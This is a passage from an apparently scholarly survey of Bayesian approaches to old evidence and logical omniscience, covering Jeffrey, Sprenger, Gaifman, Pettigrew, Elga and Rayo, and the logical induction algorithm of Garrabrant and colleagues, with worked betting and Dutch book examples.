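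Howson's own solution comes from an older tradition, objective Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how plausible a claim is given stated information, not what somebody believes on a particular date. One can therefore ask how probable Mercury's orbit is under each theory without including the fact that astronomers had observed it. The probability is close to 1 given general relativity and tiny given Newtonian physics. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on general relativity after the evidence are the initial odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. As an invented example, a ratio of 10,000 would turn odds of 1 to 100 into odds of 100 to 1. Howson argues that the theory's simplicity and physicists' confidence in it justify non-negligible initial odds, whose exact value hardly matters.

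Howson's account explains well why the orbit is good evidence, without changing the probability axioms. It does not explain how Einstein's credence could rationally rise on the day he finished the calculation. Howson says he is describing only the reasoning of an ideal reasoner who has been told that the theory entails the orbit, not Einstein's. Einstein had to find that out, so Garber's question about bounded reasoners remains unanswered.

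### When learning an entailment should raise credence

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey tried to supply the condition missing from Garber's theorem, with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. His example is Newton, who expected his theory of gravitation to explain the tides. Jeffrey supposes that Newton expected this before he knew the detailed facts about them. Let S be "the theory implies something definite about the tides" and T be "the theory implies the truth about the tides". Jeffrey proves that learning T raises a reasoner's credence in the theory if she is not already sure that the theory implies nothing false about the tides, and if learning S alone would not make her less confident in the theory.

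The proof relies on the fact that a true theory cannot imply a falsehood. Whenever the theory is true, S and T are therefore either both true or both false, so "the theory is true and S" has the same credence as "the theory is true and T". But T on its own is less likely than S, because the theory might imply something false. Suppose the theory has credence 0.3, S has 0.5, T has 0.3, and "the theory is true and S" has 0.15. Learning S leaves the credence in the theory at 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, while learning T raises it to 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

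The condition about S excludes some strange cases. Jeffrey says that if a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, that would count against the theory, because the most likely explanation is that it is inconsistent and therefore implies everything.

Eells replies that the condition also fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a scientist has credence 0.6 in a theory, is certain of e, and thinks the theory is as likely to imply "not e" as to imply e. If she learns only that it implies one or the other, she should think it has an even chance of implying something false. Her credence in the theory must then fall to 0.5 or below, which violates Jeffrey's condition. Yet if she learned that the theory implies e, her credence might well rise to 0.9. Eells doubts that any formal condition picks out exactly the cases in which an entailment should raise credence,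 because that depends on the subject matter and on what else the person believes.

Jan Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) does without Jeffrey's condition. It uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theory's principles but is an imperfect logician and does not know the whole observational record, so that e is uncertain for her. Three assumptions do the work:

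- If the theory is true and entails e, then e is certain.
- If the theory is false, then learning that it entails e does not change the credence in e.
- If the theory is true but does not entail e, then the credence in e is below a certain ceiling. When the entailment is independent of the theory's truth, the ceiling is 1.

The paper supports the middle assumption with a story about Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. He mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket if he had gone. His remark gives us no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy one now.

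These assumptions imply that the theory has a higher credence given both e and the entailment than given e alone. For example, suppose the theory has credence 0.3 and the entailment, which is independent of the theory, has credence 0.4. Suppose also that e has credence 0.5 if the theory is true but does not entail it, and 0.2 if the theory is false. The theory then has credence 0.6 given e, and about 0.68 given both e and the entailment.

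Sprenger thus depends on hypothetical credences, which van Fraassen thought nobody could specify. Sprenger answers that scientists routinely judge how probable the evidence would be if a theory were true or false, for instance when they review a paper. Howson denies that a subjective Bayesian can use such credences, because subjective Bayesianism requires a person's probabilities to reflect what she actually believes.

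Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed another repair in 2015. As Howson describes it, they replace the entailment with the claim that the theory satisfactorily explains the evidence, and add a similar claim about its nearest competitor. Given four constraints on these claims, learning that the theory explains the evidence raises credence in the theory, whether or not the evidence is certain. Howson objects that what counts as a satisfactory explanation follows from a person's background information. If the theory does explain the evidence, she should already be certain that it does, so any lower credence is incoherent. This objection assumes the logical omniscience that Garber's approach gives up, so it will not persuade anyone who shares his starting point.

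David Kinney's objection to both repairs is harder to dismiss. Sprenger, Hartmann and Fitelson want to cover theories that make the evidence probable without entailing it. Kinney argues that for such theories the repairs' assumptions are either false or poorly supported, depending on the kind of explanation. Sprenger's example shows how this can happen. If the numbers stay the same but the scientist discovers that the theory explains e by giving it a probability of only 0.3, her credence in the theory given e falls from about 0.47 to about 0.39, because the theory makes the evidence less likely than she had expected. Sprenger's theorem excludes this case, since its ceiling drops along with the probability that the theory gives to e, but scientists sometimes find that a theory explains an old fact less well than they had hoped.

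## Views that require only the logic a reasoner can carry out

Hacking's axioms require no logic beyond what the bettor already knows, while Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology in her language. Most people are between these extremes, since they see at once that "sunny and windy" entails "sunny" but miss consequences that take pages to derive. Several philosophers have tried to describe a standard that fits them. By the weighted-average result, setting such a standard means choosing a set of valuations that includes some logically impossible ones but excludes the obviously impossible ones.

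### How obvious steps add up

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, prove that no single set of credences can meet such a standard. Suppose that each sentence in the list A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously entails the next. A reasoner respects an entailment if she is at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. If she respects every step in the list, then

c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ),

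so her credence in Aₙ is at least as high as her credence in A₁. But a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps and end in a conclusion that nobody would have guessed. A rule that makes her respect every obvious entailment therefore makes her respect many that are not obvious.

Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that the same thing happens to valuations. A valuation that makes A₁ true and Aₙ false must go from a true sentence to a false one somewhere along the list, and at that point it breaks an obvious step. So if we throw out every valuation that breaks an obvious step, only the logically possible ones remain.

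The standard could let credence drop slightly at each step, say by 0.001, so that a reasoner could be certain of the first line of a thousand-step proof and give the last line no credence. But she would then also be allowed to think "sunny and windy" slightly more likely than "sunny", which is the kind of mistake the standard was supposed to forbid.

Anyone who wants a middle position must therefore give something up, perhaps the demand that a reasoner respect every obvious step at all times, or the assumption that she has one set of credences covering every sentence in the chain.

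### A small stock of sentences and proof steps

In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed assigning credences within a structure he called a local algebra. It is built from a finite set of sentences and a limited set of proof steps, and sentences that those steps prove equivalent count as a single element. Elements combine by "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way, and credences over them must obey the ordinary probability axioms. An equivalence that takes further steps to prove does not constrain the reasoner's credences.

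For example, suppose a bettor wonders whether 8,051 is prime, and her stock contains three sentences, "8,051 is prime", "8,051 has a prime factor below 10" and "8,051 has a prime factor between 10 and 90". Since 90 × 90 is 8,100, the number is prime exactly when the other two sentences are both false. If she can use only that fact, four cases are open to her. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves a remainder each time, which rules out the two cases with a prime factor below 10. Dividing by 83 shows that the number is not prime, because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

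| Steps the algebra allows | Cases left | Elements | Credence in "8,051 is prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule about factors below 90 | 4 | 16 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Also division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 2 | 4 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Also division by 83 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, "8,051 is prime" and "8,051 has no prime factor between 10 and 90" are the same element, although full arithmetic would make both false. About one in nine numbers of this size is prime, and division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 eliminates roughly three quarters of all numbers, so a credence of about 0.49 in "prime" is sensible. She must then give 0.51 to "a prime factor between 10 and 90". If she gives it 0.4, a bookie can buy $1 bets on "prime" and "a prime factor between 10 and 90" from her for 89 cents in total, and she will have to pay out a dollar.

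Within the algebra, the reasoner must respect whole chains of obvious steps. This does not require omniscience, because the algebra is small. If one line of a proof is missing from the stock of sentences, nothing connects the lines before it with the lines after it. But the demands on her then depend on what the stock contains. If someone added every line of a thousand-line proof and allowed the step from each line to the next, she would immediately have to be certain of its conclusion, although each step would be as easy as before.

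Skipper and Bjerring also doubt that a restricted language is the right way to represent human limits. People miss consequences mainly because they lack the time and mental capacity to derive them, even in a language they know well. Skipper and Bjerring direct this objection at Garber, but it applies to any account that limits a reasoner to a small set of sentences.

### Credences after n steps of reasoning

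Skipper and Bjerring limit the number of inference steps. Given a set of inference rules, they say that one sentence *n-entails* another if a reasoner can get from the first to the second in at most n applications of the rules. For example, if the only rule is that a conjunction yields either of its parts, then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 2-entails A, but it doesn't 1-entail A because the first application yields only "A and B". They leave the rules and the value of n open, because how much a particular person can infer is an empirical matter.

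The reasoner spreads probability over worlds, and her credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. The worlds can be impossible ones, and an impossible world can be any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. So before she has done any reasoning, the theory doesn't require her to respect even the simplest entailment.

Skipper and Bjerring use logic in their rule for learning. When an agent reasons for n steps, she replaces each impossible world with an *n-expansion* of it, which contains all the old sentences and possibly some new ones that follow from them within n steps. The new world has the same probability as the old one. They prove that if A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, then she can bring her credence in B to at least x through some n-step reasoning. She can also become certain of any tautology she can prove in n steps.

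The bettor described earlier has credence 0.6 that a banknote's serial number is a multiple of 9 (A) and 0.5 that its digits add up to a multiple of 3 (B). She might give 0.5 to a world where both are true, 0.4 to one where both are false, and 0.1 to one where A is true and B is false. Her rules might be that a multiple of 9 is a multiple of 3, and that the digits of a multiple of 3 add up to a multiple of 3. She cannot infer B from A in one step, but with two steps she can add B to the third world, which raises her credence in B to 0.6.

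This answers the argument about chains by denying that n-entailment is transitive. A may 1-entail M, and M may 1-entail B, without A 1-entailing B. The theory also describes only what she *can* come to believe by reasoning. The inequalities in the chain never all have to hold at the same time, so they don't require omniscience.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that a theory of rationality should say what people ought to infer as well as what they can. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference they can. A reasoner who did would fill her mind with trivialities, just as someone who collected all the evidence she could would collect many useless facts. They think a formal theory shouldn't be expected to specify which inferences a reasoner draws, any more than which evidence she gathers. The reply is fair, but it means that a reasoner who never infers anything breaks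 no rule of the theory.

The learning rule also has an awkward effect on betting prices. An expansion only adds sentences, so the banknote bettor's third world still contains "not B" after she adds B, and it now counts towards her credence in both. Her credence in B is 0.6 and her credence in "not B" is still 0.5, so a bookie can sell her bets on both for a total of $1.10, and she will collect only a dollar. Before she did any reasoning, the two credences added up to 1. Skipper and Bjerring do not offer a Dutch book argument, and they allow worlds that contain contradictions. Still, it is odd that two correct inferences expose her to a book that any bookie could spot.

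### Planning for what a calculation will show

Pettigrew has the reasoner drop the contradictory case and scale up the weights of the others. The banknote bettor drops the case where A is true and B is false and divides the other weights by 0.9. Her credences in A and B both become about 0.56, and her credence in "not B" becomes 0.44. She becomes less confident that the number is a multiple of 9, because some of her confidence came from a case that cannot happen.

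Pettigrew calls this rule superconditioning because it extends conditionalization to discoveries that the reasoner had no sentence for. The rule constrains the credences she plans, before learning anything, to adopt after each possible discovery. There must be a set of weights on her open cases that gives her present credences. For each possible discovery, the same weights must also give her planned credences once she drops the excluded cases and rescales. Pettigrew proves that a bookie can guarantee her a loss, using some bets now and some later, exactly when no such weights exist.

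In Pettigrew's example, a bettor has credence 1/4 in P, 2/3 in Q and 3/4 in "P or Q", and understands how the third sentence depends on the other two. Her credences imply a probability of 1/6 that P and Q are both true, 1/12 that only P is, 1/2 that only Q is and 1/4 that neither is. She is about to do a calculation that will show whether both are true. If it shows that they are not, she rules out the first case, and her credences in P, Q and "P or Q" should become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10.

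Suppose she plans to keep her credence in P at 1/4 in that event. Before the calculation, a bookie buys from her a 25-cent bet on P and a 75-cent bet on "P or Q", and sells her a 75-cent bet on Q. At her prices, she receives 12.5 cents more than she pays. If the calculation shows that P and Q are not both true, he then sells her a $1 bet on P for 25 cents.

| Case | Her result on the first three bets | Her result on the later bet | Total |
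|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | −12.5 cents | no bet | −12.5 cents |
| Only P true | −87.5 cents | +75 cents | −12.5 cents |
| Only Q true | +12.5 cents | −25 cents | −12.5 cents |
| Neither true | +12.5 cents | −25 cents | −12.5 cents |

The bookie needs to know only what the reasoner plans to do in each event, not how the calculation will turn out. Pettigrew also proves a matching result about accuracy. If the reasoner's plan violates the rule, some other combination of present and planned credences is certain to be more accurate in total.

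None of this obliges her to do the calculation. Pettigrew does not require her to respect an entailment just because it is obvious, so the chain argument does not apply to his view. He replaces the line between obvious and subtle logic with a comparison between the effort of reasoning and its expected benefit. A reasoner is open to criticism for not working something out if she could expect the answer to improve her decisions, or the accuracy of her credences, enough to outweigh the effort. Seeing that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" takes almost no effort, so not knowing it is hard to excuse. By this standard, he can expect more of a logic teacher than of a first-year student, who would find the same derivation much harder. He still requires logical omniscience of unlimited minds, because they reason without effort, but he does not require them to know every empirical fact, because gathering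 evidence might still take resources.

Chains of inference can still cause trouble once she has done some reasoning. Suppose she has credences in all the sentences of a long proof and has checked each step on a different day, each time ruling out the cases that break it. No remaining case makes the first line true and the last line false, so her credences must now respect the whole entailment, even if she has never thought about the steps together. Pettigrew considers the similar objection that a sentence might be true in all her remaining cases without her realising it. He answers that this cannot happen, because she must have ruled out the other cases herself. But she could have ruled them out a few at a time without noticing what was left.

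### One mind with several sets of credences

A crossword solver has to complete a word from four blanks followed by the letters M and T. If asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, she would say yes at once, but she cannot think of the word when she looks at the blanks. Elga and Rayo take this example to show that we have to ask what information a person can use for a given purpose, not just what information she has.

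They therefore represent one person by a table. Each row describes a kind of situation in which she might have to choose, such as working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, or working on it without. Each row has its own set of credences, which obeys the probability axioms. She should choose the action with the highest expected utility by the credences in the row that fits her situation. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had suggested in the 1980s that a mind might be divided in this way.

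The rows differ in how much logic they include. In each row, the salient sentences are the ones she is attending to. Elga and Rayo require "and", "or" and "not" to work normally when applied to salient sentences. If "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are salient, then in that row she can't be more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of either part. Now suppose the salient sentences are "it is sunny" and "it is windy and rainy", and she is not attending to "it is rainy" on its own. The theory requires her to see that "it is sunny, and it is windy and rainy" entails "it is windy and rainy", but it does not yet require her to see that "it is windy and rainy" entails "it is rainy".

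With several sets of credences, the inequalities can no longer be chained together. In one row, her credence in A₁ is no higher than her credence in A₂, and in another, her credence in A₂ is no higher than her credence in A₃. Nothing follows about A₁ and A₃, because her credence in A₂ may differ between the two rows. She is logically competent because she respects each obvious entailment in at least one row, but no single row has to respect them all.

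Elga and Rayo apply this to Frege in the years before Russell's letter. Every obvious consequence of Frege's axioms appeared somewhere in his table. But he had not used any row that brought to mind the instance of his fifth axiom that leads to the contradiction, until Russell pointed it out.

Unusually, the theory does not need impossible worlds. A row can give some credence to "A and B" being true and A being false by including possible worlds in which people use the word "and" differently, even though ordinary logic rules out that combination of truth values. One might object that Frege was wrong about mathematics, not about what words mean. Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes depends on how he is disposed to speak, reason and act across all the rows, so a belief about mathematics need not match a high credence in any one of them. This makes ordinary belief rather distant from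 the credences that are supposed to represent it.

Elga and Rayo's table avoids a problem about choice that arises if a person has one set of incoherent credences over sentences. She may value "play the note with the second finger from the left" and "play it with the fourth finger from the right" differently, although on a left hand both mean the ring finger. A theory of choice would then have to specify which description counts. Each row of the table assigns credences to sets of worlds, so an action has the same value in that row however one describes it.

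### Watson's bet

Thinking changes the table. When a reasoner attends to new sentences, the logical facts about them become obvious to her, and every row conditionalizes on those facts. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet that Professor Moriarty arranges for Dr Watson. For £5, Watson can buy a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

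Here S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy". The sentence is a contradiction because its first half is true only if S is true, and its second half is true only if W is true and S is false.

At first Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole. In a simple version of the model, he treats the truth of each sentence as a separate toss of a fair coin, except where he can see a connection. His credence in Moriarty's sentence is then 1/2, and the bet seems to be worth £45 more than it costs. He decides to think first. He attends to "S" and "not W" and sees when their conjunction is true. He then sees that the first half of the sentence is equivalent to S, and continues in this way until every row gives the whole sentence credence 0, so he turns down the bet.

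Elga and Rayo treat each shift of attention as an action, which is rational if it has the highest expected utility at the time. When Watson's credence is 1/2, working out the answer first would save him £5 in half the cases, so doing so is worth up to £2.50 of effort. At a price of £45, it would be worth up to £22.50. This is close to Pettigrew's comparison of costs and benefits, but Elga and Rayo also require some logic of Watson before he starts to think.

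The minimum logic to require of a reasoner is hard to set correctly. Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo a counterexample to their theory. A poker player is attending to "the next card is an ace", with credence 4/52, and "the next card is a heart", with credence 13/52. Her credence in the ace of hearts is 1/52. The theory then requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52. Many people would not do that sum during a game, and it seems harsh to call them irrational. Elga and Rayo accept the point. They expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to state briefly, and that different discussions would call for different standards.

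A person with several sets of credences is also open to a kind of Dutch book that can't be seen in any one set. Suppose she gives credence 0.2 to "some English word ends in MT" when no example comes to mind. A bookie buys a $1 bet on it from her for 20 cents, mentions the word "dreamt", and sells the same bet back to her for 99 cents. She loses 79 cents however the bet turns out. The bookie told her nothing she did not know, so Hacking's test seems to count the loss against her. On Elga and Rayo's rule, each trade was rational when she made it. But the loss gives her a reason to search her memory before she names a price, and they hold that rational people will often think in ways that make their states of mind more unified.

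## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Hacking's axioms let a bettor assign almost any credences to two sentences whose connection she has not noticed. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the usual requirements until someone proves the connection does not settle what her credences should be before then, when she may already suspect that the sentences are connected. Their proposal, *logical induction*, places strong requirements on a reasoner in the long run but very weak ones on any particular day.

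Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed logical induction at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published it in 2016. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price for every sentence each day while a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. Efficient programs trade against her at those prices. She may sometimes lose money to them, but no program should be able to make unlimited profits from her while risking only a fixed sum.

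### Daily prices and published theorems

Most people can see at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen ones is. To separate what a reasoner already believes from what she could work out, Garrabrant and colleagues have her record her credences in a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On day n she fills in column n. The number she enters for a sentence φ, written Pₙ(φ), is also her price for a $1 bet on φ, called a share, and anyone may buy from her or sell to her at that price. She can fill in only finitely many cells a day, and the empty ones count as 0. A program must be able to compute the whole sequence of columns.

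The *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite set of sentences Dₙ by day n and never withdraws any, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. It might represent a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner isn't given the sentences' meanings. If someone numbered the basic sentences of arithmetic, the reasoner would receive only items such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" and "number 8517 is false".

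As in the classical argument, a set of valuations determines which losses count, but here the set shrinks as the days pass. Call a valuation *open* on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. At the start, nearly every combination of truth values is open, including some that make "1 + 1 = 2" false. As in Garber's account, valuations must respect truth tables from the start, but the rules for "some" and "every" exclude valuations only after the process has published the relevant sentences. Because this standard is weak, a program can always check which combinations of truth values are open for a finite list of sentences.

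### Traders

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n, Tₙ, is a formula that takes the prices posted up to and including that day and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula may combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. Every such formula is continuous, so a very small change in prices produces only a small change in the number of shares traded.

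A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its formula for day n in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly because it is convenient. Stricter limits on the traders would give a less capable reasoner with a faster algorithm.

A trader can profit without knowing whether φ is true. For example, it might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" each day, buy shares in the cheaper sentence and sell the same number in the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of one sentence for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of the other for 5 cents. The payoffs cancel in every open valuation, so it gains a cent.

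To find what a trader's holdings are worth in a valuation v at the end of day n, one adds up its gains on every order so far:

Gₙ(v) = the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences φ, of Tᵢ(φ) × (v(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

Each term has the same form as a bettor's gain in the classical argument, a stake multiplied by the difference between truth value and price. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate an order with three sentences, one of them Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and the conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net payment of $2.47. Its holdings are then worth the following, after subtracting what it paid:

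| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the trader's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | +$0.53 |
| true | false | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

Until the deductive process outputs "1 + 1 = 2", all four rows are possible, and the trader could be down as much as $6.47. That output rules out the last two rows, so the trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, even though nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

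### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the values Gₙ(v), over all days n and all valuations v open on day n, are bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is published as a theorem, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share it holds. If the sentence is published on day 20, the trader has risked at most $9.50. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in every open valuation, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the reasoner.

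A trader can profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Let φ and ψ be sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, although they prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", every open valuation makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars. Under Hacking's rule, by which a bet pays only when somebody finds out that the sentence is true, this trader would never collect anything.

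The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner's prices, given the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of prices that meets this criterion a *logical inductor* and proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems addressed to mathematicians, suggests using such prices when a program has to predict whether another program will cooperate with it before it can prove the answer. The program can use the price of "the other program cooperates" as its credence.

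### Why losses count in every open valuation

The criterion values a trader's holdings under every open valuation, because no program could avoid exploitation if only the actual truth counted. Suppose the axioms leave a sentence φ undecided and its price stays near 50 cents. One trader buys a share every day and another sells one. If only the actual truth counted, one of them would gain about 50 cents a day without limit, and the same problem would arise at any other price that stayed away from φ's truth value. The reasoner would be safe only if her prices approached the true value of every sentence of arithmetic, which by Tarski's theorem no program can achieve. When every open valuation counts, the buyer's possible losses grow without limit because φ may be false, and the seller's do because φ may be true. Neither trader exploits the reasoner, so she can reasonably leave the price where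 it is.

The rule also excludes traders who profit by taking ever larger risks. If a price keeps rising and falling, a trader might buy 10 shares when it is low and sell them when it is high, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money in every round, but each time it holds more shares that could turn out to be worthless, so its possible losses have no limit. To exploit the reasoner, a trader has to keep its holdings small enough that a fixed budget would cover its losses each day in the worst case left open by the theorems published so far.

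### Why traders must react continuously

The right price for the reasoner depends on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the price. Because of this circularity, she may have no safe price. A sentence of arithmetic can refer to her prices, because a program computes them. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". If she posts 40 cents, χ is true and a buyer gains 60 cents. If she posts 50 cents or more, χ is false and a seller gains at least 50 cents. The bettor's prices failed in the same way on the program D, which was used to show that no program can be certain of every theorem.

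Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents whatever price she posted. With a new sentence of this kind each day, it could settle each bet before placing the next and keep gaining forever, so no prices would meet the criterion.

The continuity requirement rules this strategy out. A permitted trader can buy one share at 49 cents or below and sell one at 51 cents or above, but its order must change smoothly from buying to selling between those prices. At exactly 50 cents this trader does nothing, so the reasoner can post that price and lose nothing to the trader. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since a continuous trader in effect sees prices only approximately. The condition favours the reasoner, because a real bookie can read a posted price exactly. Without it, though,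 she would have to correctly price a sentence that is false whenever its price makes it look likely.

### Prices that one trader cannot beat

The algorithm that meets the criterion has three parts. The first, the market maker, handles a single trader and receives that trader's formula for the day in advance.

The task is easy with only one sentence. If the trader would buy shares even at a price of 1 dollar, the market maker posts 1 dollar, and the trader pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. If the trader would sell even at a price of 0, the market maker posts 0, and the trader gives shares away. Otherwise the trader buys at some prices and sells at some higher ones, and because its order varies continuously with the price, it does neither at some price in between. *Defensive forecasting* had earlier used continuity in the same way, in a game between a forecaster and a gambler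 called Skeptic. If Skeptic's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can choose probabilities so that Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever the outcomes.

With many sentences the prices interact, since a trader's order for A may depend on the price of B. The market maker therefore uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. A list of k prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The map takes each price, adds the number of shares that the trader would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

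new price of φ = max(0, min(1, P(φ) + T(φ))).

Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the proof only needs the price to rise when the trader buys and fall when it sells. At a fixed point of the map, the trader can be buying φ only if its price is already 1, and selling φ only if its price is already 0, so it cannot gain from either trade in any valuation.

Suppose a trader has noticed that A entails B. Whenever A's price is above B's, it sells shares of A and buys shares of B, each in a quantity equal to the price difference. Suppose the prices are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, like the credences of the bettor who doubted the rule about digit sums. The trader sells 0.1 of a share of A and buys 0.1 of a share of B, so the map moves the prices to 0.5 and 0.6. At those prices the trader makes no trades, so the map leaves them unchanged. This happens exactly when B costs at least as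 much as A. The prices that meet this condition form the triangle of credences that the classical argument allows when A entails B, and the market maker finds prices in that triangle using no information about A and B beyond the trader's formula.

A fixed point may involve irrational prices, which the reasoner cannot write down. The market maker therefore tries lists of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader's order for day n gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every valuation. Such prices always exist near the fixed point, and checking a candidate takes finitely many steps because the order involves finitely many sentences. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1 dollar.

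### Combining all the traders into one

The market maker can set prices that a given trader cannot exploit, but there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders. The other two parts of the algorithm combine them all into a single trader, the trading firm.

Adding their orders together would not work, because one trader's losses could outweigh another's profits. If one gains a dollar a day and another loses two, together they lose a dollar a day and exploit nobody. The second part, the budgeter, therefore limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars, measured in the worst open valuation. Suppose a trader with a budget of 10 dollars is already 6 dollars down in some open valuation, and its order for today could lose another 8 dollars there. Since only 4 dollars remain, the budgeter cuts the whole order in half and allows no more trades from the next day on. The budgeter does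 not affect a trader that never comes close to losing b dollars. By definition, a trader that exploits the reasoner has a limit on its possible losses, so some budget is large enough not to restrict it. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), which extends the forecasting result to more general outcomes, the gambler faces a similar restriction and must keep his capital from falling below zero however the others play.

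The trading firm then needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the firm runs each program it is considering for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid formula by then, the firm uses it, and otherwise that trader makes no trade. Every efficiently computable trader appears on the list.

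The firm starts using trader number k on day k. It runs a separate copy of the trader for each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and multiplies that copy's orders by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The copies together can then never lose more than 2 dollars, so if one copy's gains have no upper limit, neither do the firm's. For example, the copy of trader number 3 with a budget of 4 dollars has a weight of 1/128. If that copy's holdings before weighting are ever worth a million dollars in some open valuation, the firm's holdings are worth at least $7,810 there. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner, the firm does too.

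Each day the firm combines its traders' formulas into one, and the market maker posts prices at which this combined formula gains almost nothing. Over all time the firm gains less than a dollar, so it does not exploit the reasoner. Therefore no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner either, and the posted prices form a logical inductor.

The published theorems affect this algorithm only through the budgets. The market maker doesn't use them, since it guards against every valuation, including those the theorems have ruled out. When the deductive process publishes φ, it rules out the valuations in which buyers of φ lose money, so buyers who have not used up their budgets can place larger orders. Sellers of φ can't do the same, because the valuations in which they lose are still open. Prices move towards the opinions of traders who have been right, much as in a betting market among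 people.

### A Dutch book against a reasoner who is slow to learn

The criterion applies to the reasoner's prices over all time, so proofs about it take the form of Dutch books that the bookie repeats. One of the simplest proofs concerns theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can list quickly, even though their own proofs may be very long. For example, φₙ might be the sentence "program P prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n", where P is slow but always prints one of these. Running P on n proves φₙ, but the run may take a very long time.

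Suppose that on infinitely many days n the reasoner prices φₙ, the theorem for that day, below 90 cents. A simple strategy takes advantage of this:

1. Wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until the deductive process has proved φₙ, so that the share is worth a dollar in every open valuation. The gain is more than 10 cents.
3. Start again.

The strategy never has more than 90 cents at risk. The wait in step 1 always ends by assumption, and the wait in step 2 always ends because every φₙ is a theorem. The gains therefore grow without bound, and the trader exploits the reasoner. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so it prices φₙ below 90 cents on only finitely many of the days n. The same argument works for any price below a dollar, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches a dollar.

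The strategy breaks two of the rules for traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues show how to fix it. It is discontinuous because it switches from buying a whole share to buying nothing when the price passes 90 cents. The revised trader buys as much as it is allowed at 90 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. It gains at least 5 cents per share instead of 10.

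The other problem is that the trader must detect when a proof has appeared, and running the deductive process may take longer than an efficient program is allowed. The repaired trader therefore spends a limited number of steps each day checking the process's earlier output, so it detects every proof eventually, though late. Until it detects a proof, it counts the share as unproved, and it never holds more than one such share in total. If it already holds 0.4 of a share that it counts as unproved, it buys at most 0.6 of a share of anything new.

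In every open valuation, its holdings are then worth at least

−$0.95 + $0.05 × (number of shares it knows to be proved).

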